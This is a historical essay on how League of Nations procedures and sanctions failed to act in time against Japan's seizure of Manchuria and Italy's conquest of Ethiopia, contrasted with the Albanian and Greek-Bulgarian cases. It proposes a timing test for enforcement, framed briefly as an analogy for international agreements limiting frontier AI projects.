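# Slow sanctions and fast conquests in the 1930s, and whether enforcement against a frontier AI project could act in time

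## The League of Nations, its two crises and the question of timing

The League of Nations was an association of states founded after the First World War to keep the peace and settle disputes between its members. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, came into force on 10 January 1920, and the League had fifty-eight members by the end of 1935. The United States never joined. The League relied on collective security, under which all members agreed to act together against any member that attacked another. Two members broke that agreement. Japan occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931–32, and Italy conquered Ethiopia, then often called Abyssinia, in 1935–36. The other members condemned both attacks and restricted trade with Italy, but each conquest was over before they could reverse it.

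Governments' unwillingness to act explains part of this record. It is a separate question whether the League's procedures could have worked, even with willing governments, in the few months the two armies needed for their conquests.

The same question of timing now arises with artificial intelligence. Proposed agreements to limit frontier AI projects, which aim to build systems at least as capable as the best that exist, rely on the other parties responding to a violation before it succeeds. Their response would come too late if the violator had already reached a decisive capability, meaning one that let it defeat or ignore enforcement.

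### How the League reached decisions

Government representatives met in two bodies, the Assembly and the Council. Every member had one vote in the Assembly, which met in Geneva each September and could also hold extraordinary sessions. A majority of the Council could call an extraordinary session. A member could also request one, but a majority of members had to agree within a month (League of Nations, *Essential Facts about the League of Nations*, 1936).

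The Council was the smaller, executive body. In 1935–36 it had fourteen members. Four great powers (Britain, France, Italy and the Soviet Union) had permanent seats, and the Assembly elected the other ten states for fixed terms. The Council held four ordinary sessions a year and had to meet at other times if a League member asked it to deal with a war or a threat of war. Japan had a permanent seat in 1931 and Italy had one in 1935, so each attacker sat on the body that had to respond to its attack.

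The League had a secretariat of nearly 600 people to prepare its meetings, but no soldiers or customs officers, so governments had to carry out its decisions. In an interview with Bashir (2023), *The Rise of Sanctions as a Tool of Modern War*, the historian Nicholas Mulder described Britain and France as the two key players in any economic pressure. When they agreed to act in the autumn of 1935, almost all the other members joined them. On that account, much of the time a League decision took was spent waiting for the British and French governments to decide.

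Article 5 of the *Covenant of the League of Nations*, as published by UN Geneva, generally required decisions to have the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, not counting those that abstained. Questions of procedure, including the appointment of a committee of inquiry, needed only a majority, so the League could start an investigation more easily than it could tell an army to withdraw.

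### What Articles 11, 15 and 16 allowed

Under Article 11, the League's emergency article, any war or threat of war was a matter of concern to the whole League, and any member could have the Secretary-General summon the Council at once. The Council could then recommend steps such as pulling troops back behind a line or staging a naval show of force. This could happen quickly. Bulgaria appealed on 22 October 1925, after Greek troops had crossed its frontier. The next day, the Council's president called on both sides to withdraw. The full Council met on 26 October and gave them sixty hours to do so, and by 28 October both had agreed. The process took six days, but both states were small and prepared to comply.

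The Covenant did not settle whether a party to a dispute could vote under Article 11. Some lawyers held that it could, since other articles expressly excluded the parties and this one did not. In October 1931 Japan prevented unanimity by voting against the Council's resolution on Manchuria. Lester (1931), in *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)*, reported to his government from Geneva that the Council had failed to reach the unanimity Article 11 required and that the resolution did not bind the parties. The League's Information Section nonetheless maintained in the League of Nations handbook that in practice the unanimity rule "has not been an obstacle", which is hard to reconcile with the 1931 vote.

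Article 15 dealt with disputes "likely to lead to a rupture". Either party could bring one to the Council, which first tried to conciliate and, if that failed, published a report with the facts and its recommendations. The Council could pass the case to the Assembly, and had to do so if a party asked within fourteen days. The parties could not block a report, because their votes did not count towards unanimity. When the Assembly found against Japan in February 1933, Japan alone voted no, and according to the notes to the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, its vote made no difference.

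This route was slow by design. Article 12 gave the Council six months to produce its report and forbade the parties to go to war until three months after that, nine months in all. The drafters did not think they could ban war, but they hoped a long pause would make it less likely. That reasoning suits a dispute in which both governments are still hesitating. Once one of them has invaded, the pause gives it time to finish its conquest, and Japan and Italy each needed less than nine months. A unanimous report obliged members only not to go to war with a party that complied with it, and did not compel anyone to leave occupied land.

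Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of Articles 12, 13 or 15 (Article 13 concerned arbitration and court judgments) automatically counted as having committed an act of war against all the other members. They undertook "immediately" to cut off all trade, finance and personal dealings with it. These measures were sanctions as this report uses the term, meaning economic and financial restrictions intended to make a state stop or abandon a prohibited act. The Council also had to recommend military measures, but members had no legal obligation to take part in them.

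On paper, Article 16 left almost no delay between a breach and the response. In 1921 the Assembly, fearing that a rigidly automatic system would be inconvenient, reintroduced some delay through a set of resolutions adopted as provisional guidance. Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions* is a newspaper reprint of them from the Ethiopian crisis. Under the resolutions, each state decided for itself whether a breach had occurred. The Council recommended a date for the pressure to begin and could postpone measures for particular states. If the pressure went on for long, the measures could grow stricter, with cutting off the civilian food supply as a late and "extremely drastic" step. The Assembly also held that nobody could work out the measures in detail beforehand, so the Council would have to draw up a joint plan after the breach.

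The first of these changes saved time in one way. Because each state made its own judgement, there was no vote for an attacker to veto. In October 1935 the members of the Council gave their opinions one by one, and all but Italy agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant. The members of the Assembly then gave theirs in the same way. A Co-ordination Committee with a delegate from each member planned the sanctions, and a smaller Committee of Eighteen drafted and supervised them.

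Those committees could only propose measures. A ban on Italian goods took effect at a port once the government there had the legal power to turn them away, and each government arranged this in its own way. Under the 1921 resolutions, the Council was to urge members to pass the necessary laws in advance so that they could act "at short notice". Ireland's case suggests that this advice had limited effect. The schedule to an Irish act of 1935, published in the Irish Statute Book as *Proposals Adopted by the Co-ordination Committee*, reproduces proposals that the committee had adopted that October, so the Irish parliament was legislating after the war had begun.

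### The two conquests

On the night of 18 September 1931 Japanese army officers staged an explosion on the Japanese-owned South Manchurian Railway, blamed it on Chinese saboteurs and used it as a pretext to occupy the cities of Manchuria. China appealed to the League three days later. On 1 March 1932, five and a half months after the explosion, the occupiers had Manchukuo proclaimed, a nominally independent state under Japanese control. The League's commission of inquiry, which produced the report *Situation in Manchuria* (1932), did not begin work in the region until that April. The Assembly gave its verdict early in 1933, seventeen months after the explosion, at about the time Japan took the neighbouring province of Jehol.

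Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 from its colonies of Eritrea and Italian Somaliland. Seven months later, on 5 May 1936, its troops entered the capital, Addis Ababa, and Italy annexed the country within days. The League moved much faster than it had over Manchuria. The members of the Council found Italy in breach on 7 October, and the first sanctions followed within days, with wider ones in mid-November. The members lifted the sanctions on 15 July 1936, when Italy still held Ethiopia.

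### A test for whether enforcement comes in time

Both campaigns ended in a fait accompli, a gain that one side takes unilaterally and that others must then either accept or work to undo. Whether others can prevent such a gain depends on two lengths of time, both measured from the start of the violation.

Completion time is the time the violator needs to secure what it is after. By the dates above it was about 165 days in Manchuria, leaving Jehol aside, and about 215 in Ethiopia. Enforcement delay is the time until measures against the violation take effect, and it has four parts. Detection lasts until the enforcers know what is happening. Decision lasts until they have agreed that it is a breach and what to do about it. Application covers the passing of laws and the orders to banks, ports and ships, up to the day the measures are in force. The last part, the time to take effect, runs from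 that day until the violator stops or can no longer go on. Enforcement is in time only if

detection + decision + application + time to take effect < completion time.

An invented case shows how the sum works. Suppose one country invades a neighbour's province and needs 150 days to take it. A group of other countries has promised to stop such attacks. Its members can impose a general trade embargo, either with no preparation or with the laws and voting procedure drawn up years before. Or they can close the one port that supplies the invading army.

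| Days | Embargo, unprepared | Embargo, prepared | Closing the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Application | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| Time to take effect | 180 | 180 | 40 |
| Enforcement delay | 270 | 200 | 130 |
| Compared with 150 days | 120 late | 50 late | 20 to spare |

Preparation saves 70 days, but the embargo still fails. It would fail even if the group noticed, decided and acted within the first hour, because the economic damage takes 180 days, which is longer than the invader needs. Closing the port works even with the slow procedure, but only by a small margin. In October 1931 the Council adjourned its discussion of Manchuria for 23 days, and one adjournment of that length would use up the margin.

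The four parts can overlap, although adding them together implies that they happen in sequence. Governments can draft laws while they are still arguing about the breach, and then only the extra days that drafting takes count toward the total. They may also have warning. Ethiopia brought its dispute with Italy before the Council in January 1935, almost nine months before the invasion, and a group that uses such months well can finish most of its deciding and preparing before the violation starts. Some measures never become strong enough to stop the violator, so their time to take effect is infinite and they fail the test however promptly governments apply them.

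Completion time is not fixed either. An attacker that sees sanctions coming can speed up its campaign, or agree to talks to delay the other side's decision. Enforcers can also lengthen completion time, since a measure too weak to stop a campaign may still slow it and allow time for a stronger one.

According to Mulder's *The Economic Weapon*, the most popular theory of sanctions between the wars treated them as a deterrent. Supporters hoped the threat of quick and universal material ruin would keep governments peaceful, so that nobody would have to carry it out. But the threat loses much of its force if a government considering an attack expects to complete its conquest before sanctions do serious damage.

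## Why undoing a completed seizure is harder than preventing it

Once an attacker holds the land it wanted, a threat of sanctions has to make it withdraw rather than keep it from invading. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, drew this distinction in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Deterrence tries to keep an opponent from starting something, while compellence, a word he introduced, tries to make an opponent act. A government can leave a deterrent threat standing for years with little effort, because it only has to wait for the opponent to make the first move. A compellent threat needs a deadline, since without one the opponent can always promise to leave later. The government making the threat often also has to start inflicting some harm and continue until the opponent gives way.

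### How a seizure shifts the burden of acting

A government that wants its neighbour's province has to send troops across the border and risk a war. But if the troops cross quickly, at a point with few defenders, and then halt, the government keeps the province unless someone acts. The neighbour or its friends now have to start the fighting or cut off trade, and they suffer losses from the first day. In a group as large as the League, each member also has reason to hope that others will bear most of those losses. While the group deliberates, the occupying troops dig in and bring up reinforcements, which makes them harder to remove.

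The attacker's own choice has changed too, because complying now means publicly giving up something it holds. In an invented example, a government values a province at 10 units. If other states enforce the rules, it loses the province and suffers 40 units of damage, and it puts the probability of enforcement at p. Attacking is then worth 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p. This is negative if p is above 20 per cent, which is enough to prevent the attack. After the seizure, the government would lose 15 units by withdrawing, through damaged prestige and trouble with its army. It will withdraw only if 10 − 50p is less than −15, so the same penalty now works only if p is above 50 per cent. The government has also just watched the others fail to stop it, which probably lowers its estimate of p.

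In *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016), the political scientist Ahmer Tarar examines why a government would seize land when it could threaten war and negotiate. The standard bargaining model of war gives one reason. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, which one of them holds. Each has an even chance of winning a war but would lose 10 in the fighting, so each expects 40 from war. If they negotiate, the state in possession can offer its rival 40 and keep 60, because the rival would do no better by going to war. If the rival can seize land without a fight, it can take 60 and leave the other state 40, which is again no worse than war. Seizing is therefore worth 20 more to the rival than negotiating. If the captured land is also easy to defend, the rival can take more than 60.

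A demand also warns the other side, which can then send a garrison or call on its allies. The danger in seizing is that a state may misjudge its opponent. If it takes 70 in this example, wrongly believing that the opponent will accept 30, it gets the war it hoped to avoid.

### What the record of land seizures shows

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, has collected data on attempts since 1918 to take territory. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), he compared seizures, in which a state takes land, with coerced cessions, in which its threats make the holder hand the land over. Seizures were far more common, which supports the view that moving first brings an advantage.

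Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) separated attempts to conquer entire states from attempts to take parts of them, and examined whether war came before or after the occupation. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then set out to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small region, increasingly one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and tried to avoid war. Altman concluded that the risk of war holds states back. He found little evidence for the usual explanation, a general norm against changing borders by force.

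Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 conquest attempts, including failed ones, between 1918 and 2024. *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, where he once held a fellowship, lists the questions the book adds, including when seizures turn violent and when they succeed. The book attributes many of the wars since 1945 to miscalculated faits accomplis, and many land grabs to concern for image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers.

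*Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) traced many seizures to officers' careers. A threat addressed to a cabinet may do little to restrain an officer who acts first and informs the cabinet afterwards, much as Japanese officers did when they began the occupation of Manchuria.

States may leave many small seizures unreversed because the land is worth little to them, so the data do not prove that reversing a seizure is difficult in itself. But attackers seem to deliberately choose land that they can take before anyone responds and that nobody will think worth a war.

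### Whether Manchuria and Ethiopia fit the pattern

The two conquests of the 1930s seem to fit this narrow definition poorly. Manchuria was far larger than the places Altman describes, and Ethiopia was an entire country whose army fought back. Both seem closer to the older pattern, in which a state starts a war and then occupies what it can.

Manchuria was large, but its seizure fits this pattern because the Japanese army took it in stages, and no single stage led to a general war between Japan and China. At each stage, the Chinese government and the League faced a new fait accompli.

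Italy's conquest of Ethiopia was not a fait accompli in the narrow sense, which depends on surprise or at least on speed. According to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, Italy began moving troops and war supplies to East Africa in January 1935, about nine months before the invasion. Mulder puts the build-up in the Italian colonies at nearly 390,000 troops and 100,000 supporting personnel. Italian ships carried their supplies through the Suez Canal in full view of the British. The war then lasted seven months.

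For the Ethiopians, then, this was a war of conquest. Because the other League members were not fighting, the Italian gain was a fait accompli for them by May 1936, although it had come slowly. The objection does show that Italy's attack gave the League far more time than a sudden land grab would have. Ethiopia is therefore a fairly lenient test of whether collective enforcement can act in time, and the League failed it.

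### Albania, 1921

The League had twice persuaded an invader to leave. In the autumn of 1921 the great powers had still not settled Albania's frontiers, and Yugoslavia (then formally the Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes) had troops along a provisional line in the north. In late October armed forces advanced beyond that line. The Yugoslav government said these were Albanian rebels from the Mirdite tribe, although they had artillery and aeroplanes.

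The League of Nations Union (1921), a British association that campaigned for the League, published an account with dates the following month. The League's Secretary-General learned of a new offensive on 2 November. On 7 November the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, telegraphed to ask that the Council meet immediately and decide whether to apply Article 16. Hansard (1921), the record of British parliamentary debates, records that two days later a minister said he had no official confirmation that Yugoslav forces had reached Alessio, near the coast. The British government had made its demand before it knew exactly how far the invasion had gone.

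The Council met on 16 November, nine days after the telegram. By then Yugoslavia had accepted the frontiers the powers had finally drawn, and its troops were withdrawing. No member had restricted trade when the British delegate dropped the request for economic measures on 17 November. Two days later the Council recorded the promises of both sides.

The League of Nations Union thought Yugoslavia had withdrawn much more out of respect for public opinion than from fear of a blockade, but the Union relied on public opinion and had reason to prefer that explanation. Mulder credits the threat, and the financial markets offer some support for his view. The Yugoslav currency was falling before the Council met, and a Yugoslav loan in London was becoming impossible to sell. But the powers had also made retreat attractive, since nearly all their changes to Albania's 1913 frontier favoured Yugoslavia.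 The threat worked in combination with this offer, and it is hard to say how well it would have worked alone.

Yugoslavia also gave way even though it had apparently gained a lot of territory. *Situation in Albania* (1921), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, describes Yugoslav forces as holding nearly all of Upper Albania by 8 November. But the advance was only a few weeks old, and Yugoslavia's hold was not yet settled. It had also blamed the rebels, so it could leave without admitting that it had invaded.

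### Greece and Bulgaria, 1925

The League acted faster four years later, when Greek troops entered south-western Bulgaria. The conflict began on 19 October 1925, when a Greek and a Bulgarian sentry exchanged fire at a mountain pass and the Greek was killed. According to *Border Incident Near Petrich Leads to Greek Incursion Into Bulgarian Territory*, by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, the Greek sentry had crossed the border to look for his dog. Further shooting that day killed a Greek captain.

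On 20 October the Greek War Ministry received a distorted report that a whole Bulgarian battalion had attacked, and it ordered two army corps to prepare an advance. On 21 October Greece gave Bulgaria forty-eight hours to apologise, punish those responsible and pay two million French francs, according to *The Frontier Clash*, a collection of press cables from those days. Greek troops crossed the border on 22 October, before the deadline. Bulgaria protested to the League the same day.

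The appeal reached Geneva on the morning of 23 October. The Secretary-General passed it to Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister and then president of the Council. By one o'clock, Briand had ordered both governments to stop. According to *A Close Shave* (1925), the Wairarapa Daily Times' summary of the League's later inquiry, Greece had planned a general offensive for half past eight the next morning. The Greek government obeyed Briand, and its order to cease operations reached the front at six o'clock on 24 October, two and a half hours before the attack was due. Briand decided quickly, but some seventeen hours passed between his telegram and the order's arrival at the front.

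The order did not end all the fighting. BTA dates the most serious attack on the town of Petrich to 25 October, and the Bulgarian authorities reported that the shooting did not stop until noon on 26 October. Briand's telegram seems to have prevented the large offensive but not the smaller clashes.

The Council met in Paris at six in the evening on 26 October. Each delegate said the other country's troops were on his country's soil. The Council gave both governments twenty-four hours to show they had ordered an unconditional withdrawal and sixty hours, counted from the same moment, to complete it. It also asked Britain, France and Italy to send officers from nearby posts to watch the withdrawal.

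On 27 October the Greek delegate replied only that his government was trying to reach an agreement. Briand rejected this and insisted on immediate withdrawal. According to *League's Terms*, a cable from the meeting, the delegate admitted under questioning by British foreign secretary Austen Chamberlain that Greek troops were five miles inside Bulgaria.

On 28 October the Council discussed Article 16 in private. The press cable *Evacuation of Bulgaria* reported an understanding that Britain, France, Italy and Spain would have their fleets ready to blockade Greece. Meanwhile, Greece sent a satisfactory reply. Greek troops began to leave around noon, and the foreign officers arrived at two in the afternoon. The last Greek soldiers were out by midnight, fifty-four hours after the Council had convened and eight hours before the officers' deadline.

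The reported blockade plan alone cannot explain much of the Greek answer, which arrived while the Council was still discussing the plan. But Briand's first telegram had already reminded both governments of the "grave consequences" of breaking the Covenant, and the Greek government could see that its long coastline made the country vulnerable to four navies.

In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Mulder described both episodes as successes of deterrence, because the threat worked before anyone imposed sanctions. In Schelling's terms, they were a mix of deterrence and compellence. Briand deterred the offensive of 24 October, which had not begun. The withdrawals from Bulgaria and Albania were compellence, because the troops had to give up ground they already held. Threats alone can therefore undo a seizure, and the circumstances in 1925 help explain how.

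Briand saved time by not asking who was to blame. His telegram dealt only with stopping the fighting, and when the Bulgarian delegate began to explain how the dispute had started, Briand cut him short. A commission later took three weeks to establish responsibility and recommended that Greece pay £45,000. Both governments accepted the Council's decision. If the Council had waited for those findings before telling the armies to withdraw, the Greek offensive would have been weeks old. Even waiting for the Council to meet on 26 October would have been too late, so it mattered that the Council's president could act by telegram without a vote.

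The politics were unusually favourable too. Britain, France and Italy agreed, and only days before the first shots they had finished negotiating security agreements with Germany at the Locarno conference. *Peace in the Balkans* (Auckland Star, 1925) reported that Count Ishii, the Japanese delegate, attributed much of the Council's success to the mood since that conference. Greece was a small state with little to give up. By the Bulgarian government's account, Greek troops held a strip 32 kilometres wide and about 12 deep, less than 400 square kilometres, which they had occupied for under a week.

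Two years earlier, in 1923, the League had faced a stronger offender when Italy occupied the Greek island of Corfu after the murder of Italian officers who were marking out the Albanian frontier. Greece appealed to the Council. Its members set no sixty-hour deadline for Italy, but tried to mediate and passed a set of suggestions to the Conference of Ambassadors, a body of the wartime Allies that included Italy.

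Officials in Geneva nonetheless treated 1925 as a model. The League of Nations' *Ten Years of World Co-operation* (1930) called it the "classic example" of the League's method in an emergency. It counted some thirty disputes in the League's first decade and described this as the only one in which hostilities had broken out, which overlooks the fighting in Albania. Even with Albania included, there was little evidence for the method, and it came from small states.

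The members tried to build on it. Under a 1928 resolution, the Secretary-General would ask the parties to any new dispute, as soon as it came before the Council, to do nothing that might prejudice a settlement. A 1930 draft convention went further by having its signatories promise in advance to follow the Council's proposals for preventing "the creation of accomplished facts", and to withdraw troops from another state's territory when the Council recommended it. The drafters had identified the right problem, but the convention would bind only the governments that signed it.

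### Gradual or sudden pressure

The League's planners generally wanted to increase pressure by degrees. They applied the reasoning behind the Covenant's nine-month pause to a government that had already begun to misbehave. Mild measures would show it that the other members were serious while still letting it retreat without a humiliating defeat. The members would keep their heaviest measures in reserve and spare civilians if the lighter ones worked.

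In December 1927 the Council approved a report, summarised in the League of Nations' 1930 history, that set out steps for an imminent threat of war. The president would telegraph the parties before the Council met. The Council could then tell them which troop movements to avoid and send representatives to check whether they complied. If a government ignored this advice, the Council could formally express disapproval and recommend that members withdraw their diplomats. A naval or even an air demonstration might follow. The report added that if war came anyway, these events, including any refusals to comply, would probably have made clear which state was the aggressor, so members could apply Article 16 more quickly.

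In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a study of many past sanctions, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott gave the opposite advice, which is to impose sanctions at full strength at once. The argument is that delay helps the target. The first shock of a trade stoppage is likely to be the strongest, because factories and merchants suddenly lose the suppliers and customers they had planned around. Given some months, they find others. The government can ration scarce goods, build up stocks and subsidise substitutes. If it knows that a harsher measure will follow in a month, it also knows which goods to buy before then.

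A shock has its full effect only if it is a surprise. Italy had been moving supplies to East Africa for ten months when the main sanctions began, so it would have been partly prepared even for a complete embargo. Mulder argues that the mere existence of the League's economic weapon encouraged Germany, Italy and Japan to depend less on foreign trade, which the League had not intended. A group that publishes its sanctions procedure years in advance gives up some of the surprise, however quickly it later acts. A large stockpile can also delay the effect of sanctions, and the pressure may then grow for a while before it fades.

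Mulder thinks a serious threat against Italy in 1935 would have included an embargo on trade and finance and the closure of the Suez Canal to Italian ships. Governments disagreed about whether to threaten something so drastic at once or to increase the pressure as Italy's aggression grew.

Italy took about 215 days to reach Addis Ababa, and the main sanctions came into force on day 46, with 169 days left. If the League had begun that day with a mild measure and added three harsher ones at thirty-day intervals, the last and harshest would have had only 79 days to work. A full embargo imposed at once would have had all 169, provided governments could agree on it just as quickly. They might not have, since a drastic measure costs the countries imposing it more and gives them more to argue about. If agreement had taken an extra ninety days, the embargo would have started no earlier than the harshest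 measure in the gradual plan, and Italy would have faced no pressure in the meantime.

So the time between steps can matter more than whether there are steps. In 1925 the Council moved from a telegram to a discussion of blockade in five days, which gave Greece several chances to reconsider but almost no chance to prepare for what might come next.

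## Manchuria, 1931–1933: seventeen months of deliberation

On 21 September 1931 China appealed to the League under Article 11, the emergency article that the Council had used in the Greek–Bulgarian conflict. By October Briand was again presiding over the Council. But this time the League took 525 days from the explosion on the railway to reach its verdict, and by day 165 Manchuria had a new government under Japanese control. The League's members never imposed sanctions on Japan, so the case shows how long they took to establish facts and make a decision, but not how quickly economic pressure would have worked.

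The table counts days from 18 September 1931.

| Day | Date | Japan | The League |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 September 1931 | Officers stage the explosion near Mukden | |
| 1 | 19 September | Troops occupy Mukden and Changchun | |
| 3 | 21 September | | China appeals |
| 12 | 30 September | | Council notes Japan's promise to withdraw and adjourns |
| 20 | 8 October | Aircraft bomb Chinchow | |
| 25 | 13 October | | Council meets again |
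| 36 | 24 October | | Japan votes against a deadline for withdrawal; Council adjourns |
| 59 | 16 November | | Council meets in Paris |
| 62 | 19 November | Troops take Tsitsihar | |
| 83 | 10 December | | Council decides to send a commission |
| 107 | 3 January 1932 | Troops take Chinchow | |
| 138 | 3 February | Troops are close to Harbin, which falls within days | Commissioners sail from Europe |
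| 165 | 1 March | Manchukuo proclaimed | Commissioners are in Tokyo |
| 175 | 11 March | | Assembly calls on members not to recognise gains made by force |
| 215 | 20 April | | Commission enters Manchuria |
| 352 | 4 September | | Commission completes its report |
| 363 | 15 September | Japan recognises Manchukuo | |
| 380 | 2 October | | League publishes the report |
| 473 | 3 January 1933 | Troops take Shanhaikwan, on the route into northern China | |
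| 525 | 24 February | Offensive against Jehol is under way | Assembly finds against Japan |
| 533 | 4 March | Troops take the capital of Jehol | |
| 556 | 27 March | Japan gives notice that it will leave the League | |

### How Japan took the cities so quickly

Japan already had troops in Manchuria, so they did not have to cross a defended border. Since defeating Russia in 1905, Japan had controlled the railway through southern Manchuria and had a treaty right to station soldiers in the railway zone, the strip of land along the line. These soldiers belonged to the Kwantung Army. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Manchurian Crisis* (1931), Japan increased its force from 12,000 to 14,400 after the incident, just under the treaty limit of 15,000. The Chinese had an estimated 220,000 soldiers in the region.

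Most of them did not fight. Zhang Xueliang, the Chinese ruler of Manchuria, was in Peking that night. Nish recounts in *Lytton Commission in Manchuria, 1931–1932* that Zhang told his troops to put their weapons back in the depot and avoid any retaliation. Chiang Kai-shek, who headed the Chinese government and was fighting a civil war in the south, had authorised this. By the Chinese account, the sentries at the barracks outside Mukden carried dummy rifles. The Kwantung Army then travelled along the railways from city to city. In its appeal on day 3, China already listed Mukden and the Korean border city of Antung among the occupied places, and reported that the Japanese had disarmed Chinese troops in Changchun.

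Foreign governments soon knew roughly what had happened. *Events Leading Up to World War II*, a US government chronology in the online library ibiblio, quotes a telegram of 22 September from Nelson Johnson, the American minister to China. Johnson concluded that the seizure of all the strategic points in southern Manchuria was an act of aggression, "apparently long planned". The League's commission took until September 1932 to conclude that the army's operations on the first night were not legitimate self-defence. Ignorance of the basic facts explains little of this delay, although one diplomat's judgement after four days could have been wrong, and the League needed findings that many governments would accept.

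### Waiting for Japan to withdraw

In December 1931, The Spectator's *The League and Manchuria* noted that China had asked for a commission of observers on 22 September and that the League had taken two and a half months to agree to send one. This was partly because Japan resisted and partly because Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of State, opposed the idea on 23 September, after the Japanese ambassador persuaded him that outside pressure would weaken the civilians in Japan's cabinet. Stimson's view mattered because the Council was keeping the United States informed and wanted its support. China also softened its request, asking the Council instead to help the two sides arrange an early date for withdrawal, according to an account of British minister Anthony Eden's statement held by the National Library of New Zealand.

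On 30 September the Council adopted a resolution that both China and Japan accepted. Japan said it had no territorial ambitions in Manchuria and would continue withdrawing its troops to the railway zone as quickly as possible, "in proportion as" the safety of Japanese people and property was assured. The resolution set no deadline, and its condition let Japan prolong the occupation because, as the Chinese delegate later pointed out, the invasion had caused much of the disorder that Japan gave as its reason for staying.

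The Council then adjourned for two weeks. Eden explained to the House of Commons that the president had recognised that a withdrawal would take "a certain time" (Hansard, 1931). Japanese delegates had reported that the troops were leaving, which would have made the delay sensible. But the Kwantung Army was advancing north against explicit orders from Tokyo, as Nish describes. The Council could negotiate only with a government that did not fully control its own army, and each adjournment helped the army more than the government.

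After Japanese aircraft bombed Chinchow, the Council reconvened on 13 October, a day early. It spent part of the session debating whether to let an American representative take part. Japan objected on legal grounds and argued that the invitation needed a unanimous vote, but the Council sent it anyway. On 24 October the Council voted on a deadline for Japan's withdrawal. The *Resolution Voted Upon by the Council of the League of Nations* (Office of the Historian, 1931) called on Japan to start withdrawing immediately and finish before the next meeting, on 16 November. Japan refused to accept a date because it wanted to agree on general principles with China first, and its single vote prevented unanimity.

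The Irish delegate nonetheless thought the League had achieved a good deal by preventing war and making a great power answer to the Council. He added, in the dispatch printed in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy's *Volume 3 1926~1932*, that the Council would have to do more to maintain its authority if Japanese troops were still there on 16 November. The troops were still there on that date and had moved much further north. In early November they had fought Chinese forces for a railway bridge over the Nonni River, and three days after the Council reconvened they took Tsitsihar, the capital of Manchuria's northernmost province.

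The dispute over Chinchow, the last important base of Zhang's forces in the south, shows that Tokyo's promises were unreliable. On 24 November Japan's foreign minister, war minister and chief of staff all assured the United States that Japan would not attack the city. China asked for a neutral zone between the armies, and the Council proposed sending observers, but Japan refused to let third parties intervene. Its troops pulled back from the area on 28 November. The cabinet fell on 11 December, and the army took Chinchow on 3 January.

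The disobedient officers also had support in Tokyo. The League's commission later found that the Japanese General Staff there had helped to direct the movement for an independent Manchuria. Foreign governments that waited for the civilians to regain control therefore also gave time to senior officers in the capital who supported the army's political aims.

### What Japan's vote cost

On 21 November Japan, which by then held most of Manchuria, proposed a commission of inquiry. According to ibiblio's chronology, Japan hoped to persuade the commissioners to approve the occupation. The Council took another nineteen days to agree on the terms, which again needed Japan's consent.

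The commission could go where it liked and report on almost any cause of tension between China and Japan. But it could not interfere with either army's arrangements or take part in negotiations between the two governments. The resolution also repeated the promise of withdrawal without adding a date. According to the introduction to the commission's report, reproduced on the Chinese site QQ, Japan accepted the ban on further fighting only on the understanding that its troops could still act against "bandits and lawless elements". Eleven days later the Japanese army began what it called anti-bandit operations, which led to the capture of Chinchow.

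Briand told the Council that the resolution dealt separately with the immediate threat to peace and the underlying dispute. He had made the same separation in 1925, but that time the Council had set Greece a deadline and sent officers to watch. In Manchuria, it left the withdrawal to Japan and sent its commission to study the dispute.

China could have avoided the Japanese veto sooner by invoking Article 15, but did not do so until 29 January 1932, 130 days after its first appeal. Invoking it at once might have produced a clear verdict earlier, but the Council would still have had six months to report. That deadline would have fallen around 21 March 1932, after Manchukuo was proclaimed on 1 March.

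### The commission's journey

On 14 January 1932 the Council approved five commissioners, from Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States. They chose the Earl of Lytton, a British peer who had governed Bengal, as chairman. The European members sailed on 3 February, collected their American colleague in New York and reached Tokyo on 29 February. This table divides the full 525 days into stages.

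| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Explosion to China's appeal | 3 |
| Appeal to the decision to send a commission | 80 |
| Choosing the members and preparing to leave | 55 |
| Journey from Europe to Tokyo | 26 |
| Meetings in Japan and the rest of China | 51 |
| Work in Manchuria | 45 |
| Further meetings and writing the report | 92 |
| Completion to publication | 28 |
| Publication to the Assembly's vote | 145 |

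The historian Miklós Lojkó mentions the delay caused by the long sea voyage, which took 26 days, about a twentieth of the seventeen months. The Council had already taken 80 days to decide to send a commission. The longest wait, 145 days, came after the League had published the commission's findings.

The broad mandate also added time. The commissioners were seeking a lasting settlement as well as investigating the occupation, so they first consulted politicians, generals and businessmen in Tokyo, Osaka, Shanghai, Nanking and Peking. They spent about a fortnight in Shanghai, where Japanese and Chinese forces had been fighting since late January. Their stay in Peking ran over because the new government of Manchukuo, whose rise to power they were investigating, objected to the entry of Wellington Koo, the Chinese diplomat attached to the commission.

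The commissioners sent Geneva a preliminary report nine days after reaching Manchuria. If the Council had approved the commission when China asked for it on 22 September, it would have saved 79 days, and if the commissioners had gone to Manchuria straight after landing in Japan, they would have saved up to 51 more. They would then have arrived around day 85 and sent the preliminary report around day 94, which was 21 December, when the Japanese army began its operations towards Chinchow. The Council could thus have had evidence from its own investigators while Zhang still held part of the south.

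If the commission had started 79 days earlier and worked at the same pace, it would have finished the full report on day 273, still 108 days after the proclamation of Manchukuo. To influence events in time, the Council would have had to act on the shorter report, or on what foreign consuls and military observers in Manchuria were already telling their governments. Briand said that such information had been very valuable. China had asked Council members as early as 1 October to send observers.

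### From troop withdrawal to the status of a state

In September 1931 the Council asked Japan to withdraw its soldiers to a zone where a treaty allowed them to be. Japan could have complied without giving up its railway or admitting that the attack was wrong, and it said it would comply. By late November the Council was also trying to stop the army from advancing further, so it discussed a neutral zone at Chinchow.

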